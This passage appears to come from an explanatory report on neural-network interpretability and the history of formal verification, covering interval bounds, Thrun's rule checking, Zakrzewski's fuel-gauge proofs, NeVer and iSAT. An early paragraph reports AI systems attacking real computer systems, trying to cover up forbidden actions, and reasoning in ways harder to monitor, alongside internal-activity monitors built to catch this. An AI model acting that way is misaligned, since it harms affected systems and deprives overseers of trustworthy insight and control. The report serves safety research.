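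*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* studies single weights instead of circuits. Most of the weights it counts as explained are zeros, which need no explanation, but a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights also passed its tests. Explaining many weights separately is still much less than understanding what the whole model does with them.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to understand an existing ordinary model. They trained a new sparse model together with maps that translate its internal values into those of the ordinary model and back. They then changed the value in the sparse model that records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. When they translated this change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. They suggest doing the same for a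 narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. This would require much less computing power than explaining a whole model.

### The leading laboratories narrow their aims

Companies that build the most capable models have also moved towards narrower questions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted during 2025 from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems more directly relevant to safety.

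Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team's main long-term aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how these work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

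One reason is that people may become less able to supervise models by reading their output. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

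The team builds monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, including tools that translate that activity into text. Anthropic already uses some of these monitors in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The monitors don't reduce accuracy, because they leave the model unchanged. But they can detect only what they recognise, and the model is still a black box.

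## How were the first guarantees about trained networks obtained?

The first proofs about trained networks covered only networks with a few input variables and few neurons. Some bounded the output over a whole range of inputs at once. Others relied on testing the network on a fine grid of inputs and bounding how much its output could change between grid points.

### Interval bounds and splitting

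A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1), for −2 ≤ x ≤ 2

Suppose engineers need to prove that f(x) never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method is to compute lower and upper limits for each neuron. For the first neuron, x + 1 lies between −1 and 3. The sigmoid is increasing, so the neuron's output lies between σ(−1) = 0.269 and σ(3) = 0.953. For the second neuron, x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so its output lies between 0.047 and 0.731. The difference between the two outputs is therefore at least 0.269 − 0.731 = −0.46 and at most 0.953 − 0.047 = 0.91.

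These bounds are correct but very loose, since f ranges only from 0.22 at the two ends to 0.46 at x = 0. For f to reach 0.91, x would have to be 2 in the first neuron and −2 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. Even x − x, which is always zero, gets bounds of −4 and 4 here. De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009) call this the dependency effect in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*.

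The error shrinks as the input range gets narrower, so engineers can reduce it by splitting the range into pieces and bounding the output on each. On a piece from a to b, the upper bound is σ(b + 1) − σ(a − 1). Because f(−x) = f(x), the negative half of the range gives the same results as the positive half.

| Range of x | Upper limit on f(x) | Enough to prove f(x) ≤ 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.91 | No |
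| 0 to 2 | 0.68 | No |
| 1 to 2 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 0 to 1 | 0.61 | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.55 | Yes |

Three pieces on each side of zero complete the proof. Proving the tighter bound f(x) ≤ 0.47 takes more pieces, because it leaves a margin of only 0.008. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the upper limit on a piece exceeds f(a) by at most a quarter of the piece's width, and about 130 equal pieces are enough. Splitting can never prove f(x) ≤ 0.45, because that is false, but a program that also evaluates f in the middle of each range would find the counterexample x = 0 immediately.

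De Weerdt and colleagues used such midpoint evaluations to find a network's highest output. They did this for reinforcement learning, where a program often has to choose the action for which a network predicts the largest reward. Their method discards any piece whose upper limit is below an output it has already found, and splits the others.

They also reduced the dependency effect by bounding each sigmoid neuron between two straight lines instead of two constants. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron is at most 0.776 + 0.105x and the second is at least 0.269 + 0.197x. Subtracting gives f(x) ≤ 0.507 − 0.092x, which is at most 0.51, compared with 0.61 from constants. The bound is tighter because x stays in the formulas until after the subtraction, so it has the same value in both neurons.

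In their experiments, computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden neurons and much faster with the number of inputs, though they tried at most three. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a current verifier that can still use splitting. It divides the input range into many small pieces, bounds the network on each, and takes the worst of those bounds as its certificate.

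### Thrun's validity intervals

The bounds so far run only forwards, from the inputs to the output. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994), Sebastian Thrun described a method he called validity interval analysis, which also runs backwards. It attaches an interval to every unit in the network, including the inputs and outputs, and repeatedly removes values that are incompatible with the other intervals.

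This is done with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the variables must satisfy linear constraints. The sigmoid is not linear, but it always increases, so limits on a neuron's output translate directly into limits on the weighted sum of its inputs. This makes all the constraints between one layer and the next linear.

In the forward phase, the program computes the smallest and largest weighted sums that each neuron in the later layer can have. In the backward phase, it computes the smallest and largest values that each unit in the earlier layer can have without pushing a later neuron outside its interval. It repeats both phases through all the layers. The intervals never widen, and if one becomes empty, no input satisfies all the constraints.

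To prove a rule, Thrun assumed its opposite and looked for such a contradiction. In the example, this means assuming that f(x) is above 0.6 for some x. The second neuron's output is at least 0.047, so the first would have to be at least 0.647, which requires x ≥ −0.39. The first neuron's output is at most 0.953, so the second could be at most 0.353, which requires x ≤ 0.39.

The program now runs forwards again with this narrower range. The first neuron's output is at most 0.801 and the second's is at least 0.199. The program then runs backwards again. For f(x) to exceed 0.6, the first output must be at least 0.799, which requires x ≥ 0.38, and the second must be at most 0.201, which requires x ≤ −0.38. No x satisfies both, so f(x) never exceeds 0.6. Because of the backward steps, the program does not need to split the input range.

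Thrun gave no general figure for how many rounds the intervals need to converge. Maire (2000), in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, later proved that one run is enough for networks with a single layer of weights, and that with several layers the intervals converge at an exponential rate on average.

The method can check any proposed rule of the form "if every input lies in its given interval, then the class is C". To find rules, Thrun usually started from a single input, for which the rule is trivially true, and gradually widened the intervals as long as the method could still prove the rule. Alternatively, the method can start with general rules, such as "everything is in C", and split those it can't prove. Rules found by querying the network on sample cases, as TREPAN does, could also be checked this way.

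Thrun tested the method on a network that predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. The arm was a Mitsubishi RV-M1 with five joints, mounted on a table that it could hit. A setting of the joints counted as safe if the tip's predicted position was not below the table's surface. He trained the network on 8,192 examples, then repeatedly picked a random setting that no rule covered yet and grew a new rule around it.

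| Rules | Average share of settings covered by one rule (%) | Share covered by all of them together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79 | 30.2 |
| First 100 | 2.59 | 47.8 |
| First 1,000 | 1.20 | 61.6 |
| First 10,000 | 0.335 | 84.4 |

Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half of the space on average. This contradicts his table, where even 100 rules cover less than half. By either figure, the first few rules accounted for most of the coverage. One of them classified a setting as safe if the second joint's angle was at most 90.5 degrees and the third's at most 27.3 degrees, whatever the other three angles were. That rule covered 17.1% of all settings.

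The remaining settings were harder because they lay close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The boundary is curved, but each rule describes a box with straight sides, so no finite number of rules can cover the space completely. Even after 10,000 rules, more than 15% of the space had no proved answer.

Unlike the trees that TREPAN extracts, these rules agree with the network on every input they cover, so a safety proof based on a rule also holds for the network wherever that rule applies. However, 10,000 rules are too many for anyone to read, and the first ten leave about 70% of the settings uncovered. The rules also don't guarantee that the arm itself will behave as the network predicts.

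Thrun doubted that anyone could ever turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, and wrote, "Neural networks are their own best description." His own method had to solve many linear programs, each of which could be slow. It also analysed the layers of weights separately, which loosened the bounds and could prevent it from proving a true rule. Analysing several layers together might allow stronger rules, but he warned that fast methods for doing so might produce rules that don't match the network.

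Later researchers who studied extracted rules overlooked this work. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) knew of no earlier attempt to verify such rules, although Thrun had verified some three decades before. Wurm showed that checking them is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no method can be efficient on every network unless P = NP.

### Zakrzewski's grid for fuel gauges

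A few years after Thrun, an engineer at an aircraft supplier in Vermont needed guarantees for a product. The amount of fuel in an aircraft's tank is hard to measure because the fuel surface tilts as the aircraft pitches and rolls. Fuel systems traditionally used look-up tables, which store the correct outputs for a grid of inputs and interpolate between them. A neural network could replace a large table with far fewer numbers. For six inputs and ten grid points per input, a table needs a million entries, while a network with 20 hidden neurons has 161 parameters.

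However, aviation authorities had to approve the software, and neural networks had a reputation for unpredictable behaviour. In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent filed in 1999, Radoslaw Zakrzewski argued that this reputation came from confusing training with use. Training can be unpredictable, but a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. Such a network simply computes a function, so certifying it should be no harder than certifying a look-up table. His argument excluded networks that keep learning in flight.

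Zakrzewski acknowledged one real difference between a look-up table and a network. An interpolated value in a table always lies between the stored values around it, so an inspector can find the highest and lowest possible outputs by reading the entries. A network's weights don't directly show these bounds, and his method was meant to supply them.

It uses a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K times d. For a network with one hidden layer, the patent gives several formulas for K, including

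K = s · (|v₁|·‖w₁‖ + … + |vₘ|·‖wₘ‖)

Here vⱼ is the output weight of neuron j, ‖wⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared input weights, and s is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1/4 for the sigmoid. In the two-neuron network, all these weights are 1 or −1, so K = ¼ · (1 + 1) = 0.5. The steepest slope of f is about 0.165, so this K is valid but about three times larger than necessary.

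Suppose that a and b are neighbouring grid points a distance h apart. For any x between them, f(x) is at most f(a) + K(x − a), and also at most f(b) + K(b − x). Averaging the two limits gives

f(x) ≤ (f(a) + f(b))/2 + K·h/2

With h = 1, the grid points are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The highest limit is next to zero, where f(0) = 0.462 and f(1) = 0.381 give 0.42 + 0.25 = 0.67, which is too high to prove f(x) ≤ 0.6. With h = 0.5, there are nine grid points and the highest limit is (0.462 + 0.440)/2 + 0.125 = 0.58, so nine evaluations and a bound on the slope are enough to prove the property for every x in the range.

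Ordinary testing can miss a narrow spike, but the constant K prevents this method from doing so. A spike requires large weights, which make K large, so the method would not certify the network until the grid spacing was about the width of the spike.

Besides bounding the network's output, Zakrzewski had to show that the network stayed close to the table it replaced. In *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001), he measured the difference between the two at every grid point and used their maximum growth rates to bound the difference everywhere else. The patent tightens this bound with the slopes of the network and the table at the grid points. If the network follows the table closely, their slopes are similar, so the difference between them can't grow much from one point to the next.

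A harder case was a network that estimates fuel mass from many noisy sensor readings. A grid over a dozen readings would be enormous and would consist mostly of combinations that never occur. Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, instead built the grid over the state of the tank, such as the fuel level and the aircraft's two tilt angles. For each state, a simulation computes the readings and the true mass, so the network's estimate can be compared with the true mass. If noise changes the readings by at most a distance d, it adds at most K·d to the error. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

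In *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002) adapted the approach to networks built from polynomials, which also replaced look-up tables in flight control. The slope of a polynomial such as x² keeps growing with x, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the range of inputs. They report that the US Federal Aviation Administration was qualifying a software tool based on their methods.

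Engineers still use grids when a network has few inputs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) removes the need for a Lipschitz constant by rounding every input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so a program can check them all. However, the rounding makes the network's output change in steps.

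*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) uses a grid and a Lipschitz constant to check the stability of power supplies for electric railways. The constant is an estimate, which weakens the guarantee because the program could certify an unstable system if the estimate is too low.

### From certainty to probability

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 points per axis, one input takes 100 evaluations and six inputs take 100⁶ = 10¹². At 20 million evaluations per second, the speed Zakrzewski assumed for a 2 GHz computer, six inputs would take about 14 hours, seven would take 58 days, and eight nearly 16 years. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the work for six inputs by 64. The same growth affects methods that split the input range into pieces, which is why *Efficient Neural Network Verification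 via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls them intractable for data such as images.

Fuel gauges were manageable, with typical grids of one to ten million points. For problems with more inputs, Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, proposed testing the network on random inputs instead. To show with confidence 1 − δ that less than a share ε of inputs violates the requirement, engineers need about

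M = ln(1/δ)/ε

tests without a single failure. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula.

In a patent application of the same year, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, Zakrzewski set both ε and δ to one in a billion, in line with typical reliability requirements for aircraft. These values require about 20 billion tests, which take less than six hours at a microsecond each. A standard formula that also allows for some failures would have required about 10¹⁹ tests, which would take more than 300,000 years at the same speed.

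Zakrzewski accepted that this guarantee is only probabilistic. He argued that regulators should tolerate this because nobody knows exactly how much the simulation differs from the real aircraft, so a further risk of one in a billion would change little. He thought they might be hard to persuade, since they were used to deterministic checks of software.

A failure rate of one in a billion per calculation is also much higher than one in a billion per flight hour, because a fuel gauge that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 calculations an hour. Keeping the risk below one in a billion per flight hour would require a failure probability of at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per calculation. (Zakrzewski gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) By his formula, confirming that rate would take more than 20 years of testing at a microsecond per test.

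He replied that one wrong output may do no harm, because other components smooth the signal. If it took three wrong outputs in a row to cause trouble, and these occurred independently, a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per calculation would be low enough. But as he noted, they are not independent, because an aircraft whose position causes a wrong reading will probably be in nearly the same position a tenth of a second later.

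Sidrane, Katz and colleagues object in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) that the safety claim no longer holds if the distribution of the random tests differs even slightly from that of the inputs in flight. Bounds from a grid and a Lipschitz constant avoid this problem because they hold for every input in the range, however rare.

Sidrane and colleagues returned to the fuel gauge with a method that needs neither random tests nor a grid of test points. Their network estimated fuel mass from nine pressure readings and three acceleration readings. It had three hidden layers, whereas Zakrzewski's proofs covered networks with one. They enclosed the simulation between upper and lower bounds made of straight-line pieces, then used an optimisation program to search for the largest possible error. They still had to divide the states of the tank into 7,488 cells, because its geometry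 came from a look-up table. The proof took about an hour and a half on 148 processor cores.

The proof allowed each sensor's noise to reach three standard deviations, which covers about 97% of the possible combinations of noise. Within those limits, the largest error was about 15%, so the proof succeeded, but it also showed that the gauge probably needed more training. When the researchers ran the worst cases from the proof through the original simulation, the errors were clearly larger than any they had found with 63,000 random samples at each fuel level. They warned that the method could not handle networks with a million or more parameters.

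## How did a 2010 tool prove bounds on a robot-arm network?

Thrun and Zakrzewski each devised a specialized procedure for bounding a network's output. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, computer scientists at the University of Genoa, instead translated the network into logical constraints and gave these to an existing solver. They describe the method and their tool, NeVer, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). When a proof fails, NeVer tries again with a more precise description of the network.

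### The network and the property

The test case was the PUMA 500, an industrial arm with six rotating joints. A network took the six joint angles and predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis. It had three hidden sigmoid neurons and only 25 parameters. A simulator supplied 141 training examples, all with positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range the researchers considered safe.

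To estimate the network's accuracy, they left out one example at a time, trained on the other 140 and tested on the one left out. The root mean squared error was 0.024 m and the largest error was 0.123 m. They wrote that these errors would be very satisfactory by the usual standards.

The tool was meant to prove that l ≤ f(x) ≤ h for every x in the input box, which contains all joint angles within given limits. Ideally, l would be −0.35 and h 0.35. The same kind of property could express the minimum and maximum dose of a drug.

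### Enclosing the sigmoid in boxes

Most of the network consists of weighted sums, which solvers handle well. The sigmoid is harder because it contains an exponential, and no program can decide every statement about such functions. Pulina and Tacchella therefore replaced the sigmoid curve with a row of boxes that enclose it.

Since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, the curve rises by at most p/4 over any step of width p:

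0 ≤ σ(z + p) − σ(z) ≤ p/4

On a step of width p that starts at z₀, the curve stays between σ(z₀) and σ(z₀) + p/4. If p = 0.5, the box from 1 to 1.5 allows outputs from 0.731 to 0.856, although the curve only reaches 0.818. One long box covers each end, where the curve is within p/4 of 0 or 1.

The simplified network, called an abstraction, lets each hidden neuron output any value in the box for its weighted sum. For any input, each real hidden neuron's output is in its box, so the real network's output is one the abstraction allows. If all the outputs the abstraction allows are in the range from l to h, the real network's output is always in that range too.

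The converse does not hold. The abstraction may break a limit that the real network respects, and such a violation is a spurious counterexample. For one input, the outputs that the abstraction allows span a range of

(|v₁| + … + |vₘ|) · p/4

where the v's are the output weights. Halving p halves this range.

For example, the two-neuron network f(x) = σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1) never exceeds 0.462. Suppose engineers want to prove that it stays below 0.55. With p = 0.5 and x = 0, the boxes allow the first neuron to output up to 0.856 and the second as little as 0.269. The abstraction can therefore reach 0.587, which is a spurious violation. With p = 0.25, the abstraction's output never exceeds 0.525, which proves the property.

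### The loop

NeVer trains the network, builds the abstraction with p = 0.5, and uses a solver called HySAT to check whether any input in the box can produce an output outside the limits. If HySAT shows that none can, the property is proved. If HySAT finds a violation, it returns a range for each joint angle, and NeVer runs the real network on the midpoints of those ranges. If the resulting output is outside the limits, the counterexample is real and NeVer stops. Otherwise, NeVer divides p by 1.1 and repeats the check with narrower boxes.

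HySAT is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that looks for values satisfying arithmetic constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not". *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015) explains how HySAT and its successors search. Like Thrun's method, the solver narrows an interval for every variable, working both forwards and backwards. When this makes no more progress, it splits an interval and tries one part. If that leads to a contradiction, it records the reason to avoid similar dead ends, then tries the other part.

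Testing only the midpoint can waste time, because another point in the same ranges might be a real counterexample. But it can't make NeVer accept a false property, since NeVer accepts a property only when HySAT rules out every violation. NeVer is incomplete, meaning it doesn't always reach an answer. If the network's highest output were exactly h, the property would be true, but the abstraction would usually still allow slightly higher outputs, however small p became, so the loop would never end.

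Engineers who verify hardware and software often use counterexample-guided refinement, which examines a spurious counterexample to find which part of the abstraction was too coarse, then refines that part. In the two-neuron example, it might narrow only the boxes around weighted sums of 1 and −1. NeVer shrinks every box of every neuron by the same factor, wherever the violation occurred. Pulina and Tacchella therefore describe their refinement as triggered by the counterexample but not guided by it. Shrinking every box is simpler, but the solver has to handle extra boxes even where the coarse ones were good enough.

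### What NeVer proved

Pulina and Tacchella started with the desired range and widened it until NeVer found a proof, then looked for the tightest range NeVer could prove.

| Range checked (m) | Result | Rounds of the loop | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | Real counterexample | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | Real counterexample | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | Real counterexample | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | Proved | 11 | 6.16 |
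| ±0.600 | Proved | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | Proved | 1 | 0.80 |

The tightest proved range, ±0.575 m, was 64% wider than the desired one. Most of the excess came from the network itself rather than from loose boxes, because NeVer found joint angles for which the real network's prediction was more than 0.55 m from the centre. The accuracy estimate had suggested a smaller deviation. If the arm stays within 0.35 m of the centre and the largest error is 0.123 m, no prediction should be more than about 0.47 m away.

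The checks took longest near the network's true maximum, where only a precise abstraction can separate safe from unsafe. After eleven rounds, p had fallen to about 0.19. Starting with a small p would have avoided the failed rounds but made each check much slower. Pulina and Tacchella measured this slowdown for the range ±0.65 m, which NeVer can prove in one round with any of three values of p.

| p | Variables in HySAT's encoding | Clauses | Solver time (s) |
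|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 |

The last check took about 27 hours for a network with three hidden neurons. The number of variables in the encoding grew only about tenfold at each step, but the number of combinations of boxes grew much faster. By the definition of the boxes, each neuron needs about 10 of them at p = 0.5, 180 at p = 0.05 and 2,700 at p = 0.005. Three neurons therefore have about a thousand, six million and twenty billion combinations. HySAT can rule out many combinations at once, but evidently not enough to keep the time down.

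### Repairing the network

Pulina and Tacchella suspected that a spurious counterexample often marks a weak spot in the real network too. The first one NeVer found for the range ±0.575 m supports this. The network predicted a position of 0.484 m, which is within the range, so the counterexample was spurious. But the simulator gave 0.17 m, and the error of 0.314 m was more than twice the largest one in the accuracy tests.

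They added these joint angles and the simulator's position to the training data and trained a new network, for which NeVer proved a range of ±0.4 m. For comparison, they trained ten other networks, each with one randomly chosen example added. The tightest ranges NeVer could prove for these were between ±0.47 and ±0.6 m. Adding a second spurious counterexample narrowed the range to ±0.355 m, compared with ±0.4 to ±0.56 m for ten new random additions. The two counterexamples almost achieved the original goal, although this is evidence from a single task.

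However, the repair depended on a simulator that computed the right answer, and people usually train networks for tasks that have no such formula. The automated version of NeVer therefore labels each spurious counterexample with the network's own output. It adds this example to the training data, shrinks p, retrains the network and continues the loop. NeVer proved a range of ±0.45 m this way, but found real counterexamples for ±0.425 m and tighter ranges. With p fixed at 0.5, it also proved ±0.45 m, but took 36 rounds and 59 seconds instead of 3 rounds and 3 seconds.

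Automated repair is less well supported than repair with a simulator. If the network predicts 0.484 m when the correct value is 0.17 m, training on its own answer reinforces the mistake. Pulina and Tacchella argued that the network should usually be accurate enough for automated repair to work, but they did not compare it with retraining on random examples labelled the same way. Adding random examples in the earlier experiment had produced ranges as tight as ±0.47 m, so retraining alone may account for much of the improvement.

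Neither version guarantees a safer network. Pulina and Tacchella report that adding a single example sometimes left NeVer unable to confirm a range it had proved before. Retraining can change every weight, so a proof applies only to the network that NeVer checked, not to earlier or later ones.

A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, points out that repair would also be impractical for networks that take days or weeks to train. Training the robot-arm network took 0.64 seconds. Checking a network without repairing it would avoid this problem.

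The blogger also doubted that the property was worth proving, since a program could clamp the output, replacing any prediction above 0.35 m with 0.35 m. But for the joint angles with the large error, the clamped prediction would still be 0.18 m from the true position. Proving the range would not rule out such errors either. Another objection was that engineers can calculate the position of the arm's tip exactly from its joint angles, without a network. The experiment is therefore better seen as a demonstration of the method than as a solution to a practical problem.

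### Were they the first?

In 1994, Thrun's program proved statements about every input in a box for a network that, like Pulina and Tacchella's, predicted the position of a robot arm's tip. They cited neither Thrun nor Zakrzewski, and believed that nobody had investigated formal verification for a learned model of this kind before.

Both researchers later helped write *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that defends their priority over Zakrzewski. It credits Zakrzewski with the first analytical approach to verifying a network's accuracy, but says he did not consider algorithmic verification. This distinction is hard to defend, because a computer can carry out his grid method step by step and the resulting bound holds for every input. The survey does not discuss Thrun. In *pyNeVer* (2021), Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella again traced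 automated verification of neural networks to their own group's earlier work.

*Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* (2016), another post on the same blog, makes a narrower and better-supported claim, that the 2010 paper was the earliest serious attempt the blogger had found to verify neural networks with an SMT solver. Using failed proofs to choose new training examples also seems to have been new. The choice of an SMT solver mattered because researchers were already improving these solvers for other purposes, so anyone verifying networks could benefit from the improvements.

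### Larger networks and other solvers

In 2011 and 2012, Pulina and Tacchella published three more papers on the subject, listed on the Genoa group's website, Neural Verification. They tried other SMT solvers and a harder robot-arm task, in which a network predicted internal forces and torques from joint positions and velocities. They also considered a local property, which roughly requires an input close to a training example to give an output close to that example's. But according to Leofante and colleagues, these early methods could handle only networks with tens of neurons.

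Scheibler and colleagues tried to verify a network together with the machine it controlled, a cart that moves along a rail to balance a pole. The network had two hidden layers and chose the force on the cart. They used iSAT3, a successor of HySAT that handles exponentials directly and so needs no boxes. The constraints had to describe both the network and the physics again for each 20-millisecond time step. Within a 15-minute limit, iSAT3 could check a simple property over only three steps.

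The researchers then added operations to iSAT3 that treat the network and the physics each as a single function, which hides hundreds of intermediate variables from the search. This extended the simple check to 500 steps, or ten seconds of motion, which took 75 seconds to compute. For a harder property, they reported results for at most ten steps. They concluded that the method was still limited to very basic safety properties. Solvers in this family can also end without a clear answer, returning a small range of values that may or may not contain a real violation.

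In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (2022), Grundt, Jurj and colleagues tested whether NeVer's boxes help such a solver. They trained sixteen networks, with 24 to 500 hidden neurons, to decide whether a train must brake to keep a safe distance from the one ahead. They ran four checks on each network, each limited to four hours, and described the sigmoid to the solver iSAT in three ways.

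iSAT finished 26 of the 64 checks with boxes of width 0.5, 32 when it built the sigmoid from its existing exponential and arithmetic operations, and 36 with a new rule that passes limits directly through the sigmoid in both directions. Grundt and colleagues suspect the boxes were slow because each one adds another case for the solver to consider. They kept the width fixed, so they did not test NeVer's whole loop, but narrower boxes would have added even more cases.

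They then used the direct rule on a more demanding property, that the network always advises braking if the train is moving at 20 to 80 metres per second and the gap is less than 400 metres. iSAT proved this for six of the sixteen networks, the largest of which had 200 hidden neurons. It also ran 360 checks on two networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons. Each check tested whether changing every pixel by up to 1% of the brightness range could make the network rate a particular wrong digit at least as high as the right one. iSAT proved this impossible in 119 cases and ran out of time in the other 241.

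## Why does proving a property of a network take so much computation?

NeVer took about 27 hours to run its most precise check of a network with three hidden neurons, and iSAT timed out on two thirds of its checks of digit networks. Running any of these networks on a single input takes a tiny fraction of a second.

Proofs take a lot of computation for three reasons. Sigmoids contain an exponential, and nobody knows whether a program can always reason exactly about exponentials. ReLUs avoid exponentials, but a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Interval bounds avoid checking each combination, but they can get looser with every layer.

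### Exponentials

A problem is decidable if some program always gives the right yes-or-no answer after finitely many steps. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, recall that no tool can decide for every ordinary program whether it is correct. That result does not rule out such a tool for the networks described so far, because they have no loops and always finish after a fixed number of steps.

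The logician Alfred Tarski showed that statements about real numbers are decidable if they use only addition, multiplication, comparisons and logical words such as "and", "not" and "for every". In the 1950s he asked whether this remains true if the statements can also use the exponential function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists the answer as unknown. Mathematicians have proved undecidability only for a richer language that also contains the sine function and the constants π and log 2. In that language, sin(πx) = 0 is true exactly when x is a whole number, so the language can express statements about whole numbers, which are undecidable.

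Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connected Tarski's question to neural networks. A program that answered it could verify any sigmoid network, because y = σ(x) means the same as (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x). They also proved a converse for networks that may use four activation functions. These are the ReLU, the sigmoid, the similar S-shaped curve tanh, and a rarer function called NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1,

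σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln(x)

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. Questions about such networks can therefore involve logarithms, and with logarithms they can also involve products, since ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b). That is enough to express everything in Tarski's question, so a complete verifier for these networks would answer it.

The converse depends on NLReLU, so exact verification of networks with only sigmoids might be decidable even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. *Verisig* (2018), which describes a verifier for machines controlled by neural networks, proves that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. NeVer's robot-arm network had only one hidden layer.

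In practice, the difficulty arises only when the limit exactly equals the network's highest output, because only then could a program that keeps tightening its bounds, like NeVer, run forever. *Verisig* notes that the problem becomes decidable for any number of layers if engineers relax every constraint by a small amount δ. According to Isac and colleagues, finding a network's highest output to within a given tolerance is NP-complete, as is exact verification of ReLU networks.

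Verifying a deployed network can still be hard even though a program could in principle try every possible input. The number of possible inputs is finite because real computers round every number. Isac and colleagues report that for networks with heavily rounded weights and values, and properties stated in terms of individual bits, verification is at least as hard as every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains NP and is probably larger.

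### On and off patterns

A ReLU is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. A network with two ReLUs shows what this means for a proof:

T(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1

Below ½, only the first ReLU is on, and T(x) = x. Above ½, both are on, and T(x) = x − 2(x − ½) = 1 − x. The graph is a tent that rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0. To prove that T never exceeds ½, we only need to check the two straight pieces.

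The same approach works for any ReLU network. Once a program has fixed a pattern of which ReLUs are on and which are off, every neuron's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Linear programming can then quickly find the highest output among all inputs that produce that pattern. A program that does this for every pattern is sound and complete, so exact verification of ReLU networks is decidable.

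However, each additional ReLU can double the number of patterns. Ten ReLUs have 1,024 patterns and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for a drone collision-warning system, each with 300 ReLUs. They note that a general-purpose solver that treats each ReLU as an either-or choice may have to split a problem with n ReLUs into 2ⁿ parts, and that such solvers are this slow in practice.

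Many patterns may be impossible, such as the second ReLU of the tent being on while the first is off. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a flat boundary in the space of inputs. With d inputs, n such boundaries create at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n boundaries. For 100 ReLUs and two inputs this is only 5,051, and a program could check them all within minutes. But with 100 or more inputs, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can occur, which is about 10³⁰. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs.

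### Bounds that loosen with depth

Interval bounds cover all the patterns at once and take little more work than running the network twice. But they lose precision, and in a deep network the loss can be large.

Suppose that x and y each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes u = (x + y)/2 and v = (x − y)/2, which also lie between −1 and 1. The next layer computes u + v and u − v, which equal x and y. But because of the dependency effect, interval arithmetic gives them bounds of −2 and 2.

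If the network repeats this pair of layers ten times, its outputs still equal its inputs, but the computed limits are ±1,024. (A ReLU network can contain such layers because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).) The outputs never exceed 1, but to prove with interval bounds that they never exceed 2, a program would have to split the inputs into about a million pieces.

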